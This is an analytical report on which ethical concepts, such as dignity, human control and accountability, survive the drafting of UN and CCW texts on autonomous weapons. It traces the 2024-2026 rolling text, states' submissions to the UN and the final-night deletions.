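# Which ethical concepts survive in multilateral AI agreements

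## The forums, their texts and how a concept can be lost

Under a December 2025 United Nations draft on autonomous weapons, states were to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" when using such weapons. States adopted the final version in September 2026, and Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, reported that the reference to ethics had been removed.

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. More recently, governments have also written joint texts about AI in general at the UN General Assembly, UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture), the Council of Europe and a series of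 summits. In these forums, states put their moral views in writing and then look for wording they can all accept, and they leave some of their original ideas out of the final text.

Five of these ideas recur often enough to follow from one forum to another. Philosophers disagree about every one of them, so these are working definitions only:

- Dignity is the worth that every person has simply by being a person, and it rules out treating anyone as a mere object.
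- Autonomy is the capacity to govern one's own choices (for machines, the word usually means only that they operate without human intervention).
- Harm is a setback to someone's life, health, rights or other important interests.
- Control is a person's power to direct, limit and stop what a system does.
- Responsibility is the duty to answer for an outcome.

### How states arrive at a common text

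The process often begins with a call for views. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* recounts that in December 2023 the General Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others on autonomous weapons, including the ethical issues. A state answers with a submission, which is a written statement of its views. The CCW's own drafting body is the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which is open to all parties. Submissions to it are usually working papers. GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists ten working papers. One was a complete draft protocol from eleven states. Others came from Russia, China, and a group of six countries that included the United States. Non-governmental organisations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) can also take part in the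 talks, but they cannot block anything.

A chair then turns the proposals into one draft. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, called this draft, the "rolling text", a synthesis of states' proposals, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A concept can already drop out at this point without attracting much attention, because nobody votes on the synthesis.

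Drafts of this kind have square brackets around words that some delegation has yet to accept. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had brackets around only one phrase, about the scope of the definition. The ethics phrase was among the formulations on which the group had "provisionally found consensus". That gave it no real protection, because the draft opened with the understanding that nothing has reached consensus until everything has, so any state could reopen any line until the last evening.

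Next come the readings, in which delegations give general reactions and then go through the draft paragraph by paragraph. On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft in the morning, gave delegations until 12:30 to read it, and planned to start the detailed reading that afternoon. The paragraphs on the human role went to an informal session in the evening. In den Bosch reminded delegations that there were 128 parties and that the report was "not just summing up what we all want" (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

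Under that kind of time pressure, wording that states accepted in an earlier text has a large advantage because they can reuse it without reopening the argument. Diplomats call this agreed language. In den Bosch rewrote one disputed paragraph to match the preamble of the CCW and pointed out that every party had already agreed to that preamble. But repeating a phrase may do very little to preserve the idea behind it. In 2021 the CCW parties decided that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the expert group, and the group repeated those words in its 2022 report. The sentence is addressed to the diplomats in the group and requires nothing of a state that uses a weapon. In the same decision, the parties called for legal, military and technological expertise but not ethical expertise.

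The last step is adoption. The CCW decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a text by objecting. An adopted report then goes to a meeting of all the parties, which decides whether to endorse it and what should happen next. In 2026 that meeting is the Review Conference, which is held every five years.

### Four kinds of text, and who can block them

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Whether one state can block its adoption depends on the forum. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Within days the General Assembly adopted the same text by a vote, and none of the three states has joined it.

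A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to states. It has great political weight when the majority is large, but it creates no legal duty, and no single state can block it. The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it.

An expert group's report has no legal force either, yet in the CCW one state can block it. This seems the worst combination for a contested concept. In September 2026, however, some delegations argued that the lack of legal force helped. Portugal pointed out that the group was not negotiating a treaty or developing new law, and concluded that states had extra room to be flexible. But the United States insisted that the report state the law correctly wherever it described something as a legal principle, and clearly mark whatever was not law. Human Rights Watch's later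 account suggests that the extra room was small. Negotiators fought over the non-binding text roughly as they would over a binding one, presumably because they expected its wording to reappear in a treaty draft.

A summit declaration is a political promise by the governments that sign it. No government can veto the text, but any government that dislikes it can decline to sign. Support has fallen at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries signed the plan from the 2024 summit in Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the one from the third summit, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* by CIGI, a Canadian think tank. (CIGI dates the third summit to 2025, while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, records a postponement to February 2026.) China endorsed the first declaration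 in 2023 but abstained from the Seoul plan. A summit host may therefore have to choose between keeping a contested concept in a declaration and getting more signatures.

The forums differ in membership and in whether they deal with military use at all.

| Forum | Who takes part | Main kind of text | Military use covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCW | 128 parties, with observers | Expert reports; treaty protocols | Yes |
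| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Resolutions | Yes, separately from civilian AI |
| UNESCO | Nearly all states | Recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | Not its subject |
| Council of Europe | 46 European members, plus invited states | Treaty on AI (2024) | No, it leaves out national defence |
| Military AI summits (REAIM) | Governments that choose to attend | Declarations and action plans | Yes |
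| General AI summits (since 2023) | Invited governments, with companies and researchers | Declarations | Not their subject |

These processes run in parallel, and states have not coordinated them well. SIPRI (2025) warned that governments may be missing a chance to align the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI. A concept can therefore do well in one forum and badly in another in the same year, even though many of the same governments take part in both.

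The Review Conference of November 2026 showed how much the consensus rule matters. Human Rights Watch had reported in September that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, counted 70 CCW parties in favour of negotiating a binding treaty. That is a majority of the 128 parties. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

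Løvold thinks the rule turns broad support for new law into a lowest common denominator. Two months earlier, In den Bosch had defended the rule to the parties, arguing that the CCW lets states with very different security interests and technical means deal with each other directly. Both seem right, and they disagree about what a text is for. A majority can write a stronger text without Russia and the United States, but that text would not bind them, and they are two of the states whose weapons the majority most wants to restrain.

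### The weapons talks before 2024

The CCW parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the group's reports year by year.

The group agreed on the early ones fairly easily. In 2017 it agreed that international humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought, applies fully to all weapon systems, and that states must ensure accountability for lethal action by any weapon their forces use. In 2018 it drew up guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. It added another principle in 2019, and the CCW parties endorsed the list that year. The 2019 report also described human judgement as essential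 to ensuring that the use of these weapons complies with international law. Later texts drew on this agreed language.

The group's 2020 round ended in April 2021 without a substantive report, and later in 2021 the group could not agree on how to record its discussions. Both times the chair wrote a summary instead, which commits no state to anything. Much of the trouble was that states disagreed about what kind of text they wanted. In 2018 some delegations had proposed a binding treaty, a political declaration or further discussion of existing law, while others had argued that no new legal measures were needed. The 2022 report still listed very similar options.

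That 2022 report shows how consensus can reduce many proposals to a few conclusions. The group had received ten working papers and spent four of the July session's five days on the draft report, but agreed on only four paragraphs of conclusions. On substance, it recognised that a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts, and that both states and the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with international humanitarian law. All of this was already law. In 2023 the group went somewhat further and agreed that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and should train operators adequately.

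At the end of 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This allowed states to negotiate the wording without settling their old dispute over whether it would be binding.

### What counts as survival

A concept survives if states put it forward and it still stands in the adopted text with a job to do there. Its position can be any of these, from weakest to strongest:

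- Absent: the adopted text does not contain the concept.
- Preamble only: the concept appears among the reasons for the text, and in none of the provisions on what states must or should do. Lawyers can still use a preamble to interpret the rest.
- Operative but voluntary: the concept appears in a provision on what states must or should do, in a text without legal force or in a clause that only encourages.
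- Operative and binding: the concept is part of a legal duty.

Expert reports often have no formal preamble, so a sentence that merely frames or guides the work counts as preamble. The 2022 phrase "relevant ethical perspectives" is an example. Even a "must" in an expert report is voluntary, unless it repeats a duty that a state already has under another rule.

In the December 2025 draft, the phrase "due regard for ethical considerations" came under the words "States should ensure". If the group had adopted it, the phrase would have been operative but voluntary, the highest level a concept can reach through an expert report alone. Cutting the phrase moved it down two levels, to absent.

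### Four ways to lose a concept

Suppose some states propose this invented sentence for a treaty: "States shall use autonomous weapons only in ways that respect human dignity and international humanitarian law." Dignity starts in the strongest position, as part of a binding obligation. Opponents could remove it in four ways.

They can delete it. The sentence becomes "States shall use autonomous weapons only in ways that respect international humanitarian law", which still reads well, so only someone who compares drafts will notice the deletion. The ICRC made such a comparison in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) and asked for the return of a limit on permissible targets that earlier versions of the rolling text had contained.

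They can soften it: "States should, where feasible, take human dignity into account when they use autonomous weapons." Dignity is still in an operative provision, but "shall" has become "should", there is an exception for whatever a state finds infeasible, and a state that has taken dignity into account can still act as it chooses. Softening has a limit. On 3 September 2026, some delegations rejected "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like treaty language, but "should" risked watering down duties that states already had, so In den Bosch removed the whole paragraph.

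The loss is harder to spot when a legal term replaces an ethical concept. "States shall use autonomous weapons only in ways that avoid unnecessary suffering and respect international humanitarian law" is still binding and sounds as humane as the original. But "unnecessary suffering" is an established legal test about the injuries that a weapon causes. If a machine chose to kill someone and the death was quick, the weapon could pass that test and still violate dignity, at least for those who think it is wrong for a machine to make that choice. Negotiators tend to present such changes as neutral. When the group replaced "functionally integrated" with "operating together" in its description of an autonomous weapon, In den Bosch said that the new words had the same meaning and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. The lawyer Aurel Sari disputed this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing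 Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), arguing that the new words could cover much looser networks of sensors and weapons. Those terms were technical and no ethical concept was at stake, but a claim that two wordings are equivalent needs the same checking when one is.

Finally, opponents can keep the word but remove its effect: "States shall use autonomous weapons only in ways that respect human dignity, it being understood that compliance with international humanitarian law meets this requirement." Dignity still seems to be on the top step, but deleting the word would change no state's duties, because the second half of the sentence makes compliance with that law enough in every case. A concept that can be deleted without changing any state's duties has not survived, wherever the word appears.

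A state can also empty a concept outside the text, through a statement for the record. A few hours before the adoption of the September 2026 report, Türkiye said it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. That reading does not settle the meaning for other states, and Austria or Brazil can go on treating the same words as a real demand. Whether the text supports them depends on how specific the measures attached to those words are.

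## What states wrote when the UN asked for their views

In February 2024, as the expert group in Geneva began its three-year drafting round, the UN's disarmament office asked every government for its views on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly had requested this in December 2023, mentioning concerns from "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives" and the role of humans in the use of force. At the end of 2024, the Assembly also asked for views on military AI in general. The answers help show which concepts governments use when they do not yet need anyone else's agreement.

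### Two questions and two reports

The answers to the first question fill most of the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a 179-page report that diplomats call A/79/88, after its document number. It opens with a summary of the states' replies, followed by conclusions by Secretary-General António Guterres and then the replies themselves.

The number of states that replied depends on which submissions are counted. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, plus 33 from organisations and others. Klare and Liang, in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, also put the number of states at 73. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) has the same 58 submissions, but only 49 came from individual states and the rest from groups of states and regional bodies. The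 annex to the UN report has fewer, with 43 individual entries, plus two from groups and one from the European Union, because the UN reproduced only replies received by 25 May 2024 and posted later ones on a website.

The major military powers replied. All five permanent members of the Security Council have an entry, as does every other nuclear-armed state except North Korea. Russia and India replied despite voting against the resolution requesting states' views, and Russia's reply begins by welcoming the resolution's adoption. Türkiye, Iran and Ukraine, which all make or use armed drones on a large scale, have no entry, and neither does the Holy See, which regularly comments on the ethics of these weapons. Some of these states may have replied late.

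Guterres concluded that there was "widespread recognition" that human control is essential to responsibility, to compliance with international law and to ethical decision-making. He called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and described the autonomous targeting of humans as a moral line. He also repeated the call for a treaty by 2026 that he had made jointly with the president of the ICRC in October 2023, before the General Assembly asked for views. His conclusions are therefore better read as his own position, for which he found support in the replies, than as something he derived from them. The word "dignity" does not appear in his conclusions. In resolution 79/62 the General Assembly noted his report with appreciation and welcomed the high number of submissions.

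The second collection is the UN report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (A/80/78), dated 5 June 2025. SIPRI describes it as the first report by a Secretary-General on the subject, and adds that the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026. According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the Assembly passed the underlying resolution, 79/239, on 24 December 2024. The report again has an annex with the views of states, international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, according to a page of the same name by UNODA, the UN disarmament office.

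The two collections are hard to compare because the second question was worded differently. The UN now asked about "opportunities and challenges" for international peace and security, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. The question did not mention ethics or the role of humans. It also set aside the case of a machine that selects a person to kill, which is where several states had brought up dignity the year before. A government that wrote about dignity in 2024 but not in 2025 may simply have been answering the question. The 2024 replies are therefore better evidence on ethical concepts, though they are biased towards mentioning ethics. New Zealand, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, for example, used the Assembly's list of perspectives as headings, so they had a section on ethics to fill.

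### How often each concept appears

Automated Decision Research counted positions across the 58 submissions:

- 47 support some form of prohibition or regulation.
- 36 support a standard of human control.
- 35 support negotiating a binding treaty.
- 27 see the CCW as the preferable or an appropriate forum.
- 12 refer to the need for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The organisation is the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, and it gives no coding rules with its counts. In one sentence it also treats all 58 submissions as the work of individual states, which conflicts with its own figure of 49. It is unclear whether the 36 include Russia, which called human control an important limitation in its reply but dismissed "meaningful human control" as a notion with no legal bearing. Still, human control had about three times as much support as a ban on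 targeting people (36 to 12), and that gap is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain.

The annex has separate entries for 42 UN member states. The counts below cover only what each state wrote in its own name, not group texts or attached communiqués. For Australia, the annex has only an outline, so the counts use its headings.

| Concept | What counts | Replies, out of 42 |
| --- | --- | --- |
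| Responsibility | People or states being responsible or accountable for the use or effects of a weapon | 37 |
| Ethics in general | "Ethical", "moral" or a related word, except in a quotation of the Assembly's request | 34 |
| Meaningful human control | The state asks for it under that name | 14 |
| Dignity | The word itself | 8 |

Responsibility comes closest to appearing in every reply. It is missing only from those of China, Greece, Honduras, India and Kiribati, and China and India both praise the expert group's guiding principles, which include it.

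The eight states that wrote about dignity are Argentina, Austria, Costa Rica, Fiji, Ireland, New Zealand, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. Two each are from Latin America, Europe, the Pacific and Asia, so the concept is not confined to one region. No African state used the word, but only three (Egypt, Malawi and Sierra Leone) have entries of their own, which is too few to conclude anything.

The replies divide more clearly along military lines. None of the eight nuclear-armed states that replied used the word "dignity", and only the United Kingdom asked for meaningful human control by name. All but Israel mentioned ethics in some way. Because all eight have a veto in the CCW, dignity seems to start from a bad position there, and responsibility from a much better one.

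Fewer states raise some kinds of harm. Fiji and Kiribati worry about damage to the environment, and the Philippines passes on a similar concern from Pacific island states about marine life. Canada, Fiji, Germany and Japan are among the states that raise bias in algorithms, but none of the eight nuclear-armed states does.

In all 42 replies, "autonomy" refers only to machines. States that meant something close to personal autonomy, such as Costa Rica, Pakistan and the Philippines, wrote "human agency".

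### Ten states side by side

Two states can use the same word for very different purposes in their replies. The table below lists ten positions, with the main concept in each, how the state uses it, and what the state wants done. Nine rows follow the texts in the United Nations annex. Brazil has no separate entry there, so its row relies on the summary by Automated Decision Research.

| State | Concept | Role it plays | Remedy |
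| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Human judgement | Helps make sure that weapons carry out what commanders and operators intend; the right amount varies | Existing law, with practical measures to apply it |
| Russia | Human control | Limits how these weapons operate, in forms that each state chooses | No new restrictions; voluntary exchange of practice |
| China | Human control; harm to civilians | States should keep AI under control and minimise harm | A legal ban on "unacceptable" systems; risk mitigation for the rest |
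| India | Control | Upholds compliance with the law, as the expert group agreed in 2023 | Build on what the group has agreed; no parallel sets of rules |
| Israel | Human control | May help to apply the law, but is not itself a legal rule | Existing law is sufficient |
| United Kingdom | Responsibility | Stays with humans, whatever the level of autonomy | Norms, standards and a statement on how existing law applies |
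| Pakistan | Human judgement | The law of war depends on it, and so do compassion and moral reasoning | A new CCW protocol; only objects that are military by nature as targets |
| Austria | Dignity | Makes some ways of targeting people unacceptable | A treaty that bans those systems and requires meaningful human control over others |
| Philippines | Dignity | The reason why humans must keep meaningful control, beyond any legal reason | A new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations |
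| Brazil | Dignity; accountability | Two of the things that meaningful human control protects | A binding treaty that bans some systems and regulates others |

Six of these ten states rely on some form of control or judgement, but they differ on what it requires. Austria says control implies that a human operator can assess the foreseeable effects of an attack "on a legal and moral basis". Russia would accept intervention by a human operator or by "an upper-level control system", and its list of ways to exercise control includes making the weapon more reliable. A weapon could therefore meet Russia's standard even if nobody could make the assessment Austria describes.

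The ethical concept a state uses does not predict the remedy it asks for. The United Kingdom and the Philippines both ask for "meaningful human control," but the United Kingdom sees no gap in existing law and wants norms and standards, while the Philippines wants to ban systems whose autonomous functions are designed for use outside such control. Pakistan never uses the word "dignity," yet it asks for stricter limits on targets than most of the states that do. China would accept a legal ban on one class of weapons, but it wants states to settle definitions first and to keep deciding by consensus.

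Norway, which is not in the table, acknowledges significant ethical concerns in its reply, then states that the most effective way to address them at present is to apply international humanitarian law properly. The reply thus mentions ethics but gives it almost no separate role, and Norway wrote it before any negotiation over wording.

Earlier counts of AI principles had the same problem. In 2019 Jobin and colleagues compared AI ethics guidelines and found that many of the same words appeared across the documents with different meanings.

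### What word counts get wrong

Some states mentioned an ethical concept without endorsing it. Russia is one of the 34 states that referred to ethics or morality, but one of its references lists operators' "moral, religious or ethical beliefs" among the sources of mistakes that autonomous weapons could reduce. A plain search for "meaningful human control" finds 17 replies rather than 14. The extra three are from New Zealand, which lists the phrase among several competing concepts, and from Russia and the United States, which both reject it. The United States objects that a focus on control would obscure the real challenges.

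States that left out the word "dignity" did not necessarily reject the concept. Kiribati and Malawi want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but neither used the word in its own text. Both, however, associated themselves with the chair's summary of a conference that Austria hosted in Vienna in April 2024, which names human dignity as a concern. Moldova also associated itself with the summary, and Mexico endorsed it in its reply. If support for the summary counts, dignity rises from 8 replies to 12. I would treat the lower figure as the number of states that chose the word themselves, and the higher one as the number that were willing to endorse it.

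Translation also affects the counts. In the UN's English version, Argentina and Cuba ask for "meaningful human control". Automated Decision Research, working from the same Spanish replies, gives the phrase as "significant human control". The Spanish word is presumably *significativo*, which can mean either. Using the second translation lowers the count for "meaningful human control" from 14 to 12.

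A group's text can hide differences between its members. The annex includes a communiqué that 22 Ibero-American states adopted in March 2023, nine months before the Assembly asked for views. It calls for the urgent negotiation of a binding treaty and for meaningful human control. Spain, one of the 22, asks for neither in its own short reply, which supports a mix of prohibition and regulation, and "clear human oversight" of AI. Group texts also mean that some states appear in the annex several times. Costa Rica appears under its own name and also as a member of the Ibero-American group, a co-sponsor of a draft protocol and a supporter of the Vienna summary.

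Even the individual replies share wording. Costa Rica, Fiji, the Philippines and Sri Lanka object in nearly the same words that these weapons reduce people to data or "data points". Bulgaria, France, Germany, Italy and Norway write about systems that operate outside human control and a responsible chain of command, a phrase from a working paper they had submitted with Denmark and Luxembourg. Kiribati quotes whole paragraphs of the ICRC's proposals. Governments that borrow a text may well agree with it, but five replies drawn from one source are weaker evidence that a concept is widespread than five written independently.

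The UN's own summary of the replies has a different weakness, in that it contains no counts. It uses "States", "many States", "several States" and "the view was expressed" without defining any of these terms. In one sentence, "States" recall that human rights derive from the inherent dignity of all, and stress the duty to ensure that human dignity is inviolable. The first half closely matches a passage from Sri Lanka and the second a passage from the Philippines, and none of the other 40 replies contains either point. The United States and Russia both objected in some form that a focus on meaningful human control is not useful, but the summary reports this as a view that "was also expressed". A reader of the summary alone would probably overestimate the support for dignity and underestimate the weight of the opposition to meaningful human control.

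Finally, the states that wrote are not a random sample, and most CCW parties have no entry of their own. Austria, which had introduced the resolution and hosted a conference on the subject weeks before the deadline, sent several pages with the conference summary attached, while Guatemala sent two paragraphs. Governments that care about an issue are more likely to write long replies, which have room for more concepts.

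## One weapons text from draft to adoption, 2024 to 2026

While the UN disarmament office was collecting those replies, many of the same governments were already negotiating in Geneva. The expert group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. In den Bosch proposed the rolling text during the second session of 2024, and delegations worked on it until the last night. Comparing the versions shows roughly when each ethical phrase was removed, and sometimes why.

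### The versions

The group began its 2025 sessions with a version dated 26 November 2024, according to *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a list kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. In den Bosch updated the text during the March 2025 session and again on 12 May. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that called the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations". So a year before the hardest bargaining, the keenest supporters of a treaty had announced that they would accept the draft more or less as it stood.

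The next version came on 18 December 2025. In den Bosch explained his changes to observers at an online meeting in January (Acheson 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). One change was to separate legal obligations from ethical ones.

After the March 2026 session he produced the version of 5 June, and on 7 July he put it into a draft final report, so the June and July versions have the same substance. On 11 August he circulated a paper of additional suggestions, which left the draft unchanged, and he discussed it with the parties three times that month. The revision of 3 September followed, and then the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, dated 4 September.

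Most of the quotations from delegates below come from United Nations transcripts generated by speech-recognition software. These transcripts are not official records and contain errors such as "powers" for "paras", so quotations from them may include a wrong word.

### Eight phrases

The table follows eight phrases from December 2025 onwards. "Presumably" marks an inference from neighbouring versions or from later accounts of what states cut.

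| Phrase | 18 December 2025 | June and July 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Adopted report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical considerations | Yes, under "should" | Presumably yes | Presumably yes | No |
| Predictability and reliability | Not in those words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human review of targets | Only as a human's assessment of legal obligations | Presumably in some form | Presumably in some form | No, according to press accounts alone |
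| Limit to military objectives by nature | Yes, as "military objects" | No | Presumably no | Presumably no |
| Bias | Yes, under "should" | Presumably yes | Yes | Presumably yes |
| Ban on manufacture and transfer | Yes, under "shall" | Yes | No | Presumably no |
| Human judgement and control | Yes, with five measures | Yes, with four measures | Yes | Yes, apparently in a different word order |
| Accountability | Yes | Presumably yes | Yes | Yes |

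The first restriction to be removed was the limit to military objectives by nature, which are objects such as tanks, missiles and warships that are military however they are used. A civilian bus, by contrast, can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and lose that status before the weapon hits it. The ICRC traces the limit to the versions of May and December 2025 (although the December wording was the vaguer "military objects"), and complained in August 2026 that it was gone. The list of measures fits this account, since it had five items in December, with this limit in the last one, and four in July. The removal took out one of the draft's few restrictions that went beyond existing law, about three months before the night that later made the news.

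The December text from the GGE on LAWS did not use the words "predictability" or "reliability", but it asked states to ensure that those responsible for a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects. The July draft required both, along with traceability and explainability, and states then cut all four. Human Rights Watch correctly counts this among the losses of the final session, though the group ended up about where it had been in December.

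Part of the idea also remains elsewhere. Paragraph 32 of the July draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires, and Türkiye still referred to a "must" in that paragraph on the last evening. When In den Bosch summarised the adopted report a week later, he mentioned a requirement that a weapon's use and likely effects "can be understood". This seems to be what is left of explainability.

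Revisions weakened the text's treatment of ethics twice. In den Bosch had to separate legal from ethical obligations in December, so the earlier draft presumably combined them. The December text required a human to assess the legal obligations but asked only for "due regard" to ethical considerations, without saying who should give it or what would count. By the following September, that phrase was gone. The word "dignity" does not appear in the December text, so it was not among the September cuts.

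The evidence is thinnest for the deletion of human review of targets, which rests on press accounts alone. On 26 September the Washington Post reported that the delegations had deleted a requirement for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a news agency's summary. Human Rights Watch does not list this deletion, and the December text has no sentence in those terms. Its closest provision is the human assessment of legal obligations, which covered "the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions" and appeared in the same sentence as the ethics phrase. The Post may have been paraphrasing a later version of that sentence. If so, states deleted both the ethics phrase and the human assessment, which was the more concrete of the two.

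The safeguards on bias probably survived. The December text asked states to mitigate both bias in data sets and "automation bias", the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on bias in the draft of 3 September, and neither Human Rights Watch nor the press reported that they were later cut.

The report kept human judgement and control, but the order of the words seems to have changed. The December formula was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye refers to "control and human judgment", and In den Bosch used the same order the following week. If the adopted text has that order, a state could argue that only the judgement has to be human. This could matter in practice, because Russia wrote in its 2024 reply that it would accept intervention by "an upper-level control system"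 in place of a human operator.

Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also narrowed the law this control must serve, from "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law) in December to IHL alone. In den Bosch described the provision on control a little more broadly, as ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which many lawyers would say includes human rights law. The difference matters to the ICRC's argument that police might one day use such weapons against people, because human rights law is much stricter than IHL about when anyone may use force.

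Accountability met less resistance, as one would expect, since 37 of 42 states had raised it in their replies. Even so, In den Bosch trimmed one of the last paragraphs to avoid "interfering in internal matters". He probably meant the duty to investigate and report on incidents, which came at the end of the December text.

At least one duty became firmer: the duty to conduct legal reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it. The December text used "should" for these reviews. By 4 September the word was "must", judging by Türkiye's statement, which lists the paragraph on legal reviews among the "must" formulations and adds that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations.

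### "Shall", "should" and the ban on manufacture

The chair cut the ban on manufacture and transfer, which was the only paragraph in the December text with the word "shall". Under that paragraph, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. A state could keep a minimum quantity for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy these weapons when it no longer needed them. The treaties that ban landmines and cluster munitions have very similar clauses.

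Some delegations rejected that word as treaty language. But "should" would have been a step backwards for any state that already considers itself legally bound not to build such weapons, because agreeing that states "should" refrain would suggest that they were free not to. In den Bosch therefore removed the paragraph and said it might become part of future negotiations on an instrument.

He did not explain why "must" would not work, although the draft used it elsewhere. The likely reason is that delegations accepted "must" only for duties they already had, and they disagreed about whether this was one of them. Türkiye came close to saying so the next day, when it stated for the record that every "must" in the text reflected existing obligations and applied to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations.

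Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the deletion but accepted it. Brazil expected future work to settle the matter. Armenia would have liked the text to cover the transfer of these weapons and the risk that they end up in the wrong hands. According to Human Rights Watch, states also removed the references to design and development on the last night. The remaining text mostly covers how states use autonomous weapons, and legal reviews are the main provision that applies before use.

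In den Bosch took a different approach to predictability and reliability. Some delegations had complained that the terms in one paragraph (almost certainly these) were not agreed terms in international humanitarian law and had no shared interpretation. He kept them because they held "great importance for a large number of delegations", and added an explanation of what each one required, as a chair would normally do to try to save a contested concept. The terms stayed in the text for only one more day.

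### The last day and a half

In den Bosch had opened the week on Monday 31 August by telling delegations that they had only 30 more hours in the meeting room. He skipped the usual general statements because he said everyone's position was already well known. The same morning, Russia warned that it would reopen the rules on observers if any non-governmental organisation accused a state party of anything.

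When he presented the revised draft on Thursday, most of the delegations that spoke were ready to stop there. The Republic of Korea said that "we are actually there" and that it was in general ready to accept the text as it was. Canada and France could accept it too, while Australia and Japan were broadly supportive. The states that wanted more described the draft as a floor:

- Switzerland called it "a minimum substantive basis" and warned that further deletions could put the whole package in jeopardy.
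- Austria also called it a minimum basis, well short of the ambition it had wished for.
- Brazil said that the text was already a landing zone, and that any wholesale deletion or further dilution would be "untenable".
- Belgium found the revised paragraphs far from perfect and told the group that "the only way to build from here is up".

Neither Russia nor the United States seemed likely to demand major changes to the draft. Russia called it "another step in the right direction" that needed some fine-tuning, and said it had not had time to study the new wording. The United States applied Switzerland's three tests to the text and said that two of them "seem to be well addressed". Its only doubts were about whether the text described the law correctly, which it called a technical exercise.

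Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that by Friday the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most other countries supported. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States had also formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the text. One diplomat saw this as an encouraging sign that the United States wanted an agreement.

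According to UNODA's meeting page, there was no formal session that morning. In the afternoon In den Bosch held a short public meeting, mostly about the definition of an autonomous weapon, and heard Türkiye's reservations. He then suggested that they "stop the clock" and meet again in another room at 7.30 in the evening. Stopping the clock is an old diplomatic fiction in which the official date stays the same until the meeting ends. The group thus adopted its report "on 4 September" in a session that, according to Human Rights Watch, ended in the early hours of 5 September.

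The Washington Post reconstructed the closed part of the negotiations from documents and three people familiar with the discussions. According to IANS's summary of the story, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each of these delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many others. The changes came too fast for smaller delegations to keep up, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026).

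It is hard to check who proposed which deletion that night, because UNODA's list of documents has no draft between the revision of 3 September and the final report. The three people who spoke to the Post are anonymous, and the US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to the newspaper. But Austria confirmed the outline of the story on the record. The following week, it told the other parties that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the table at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had been removed.

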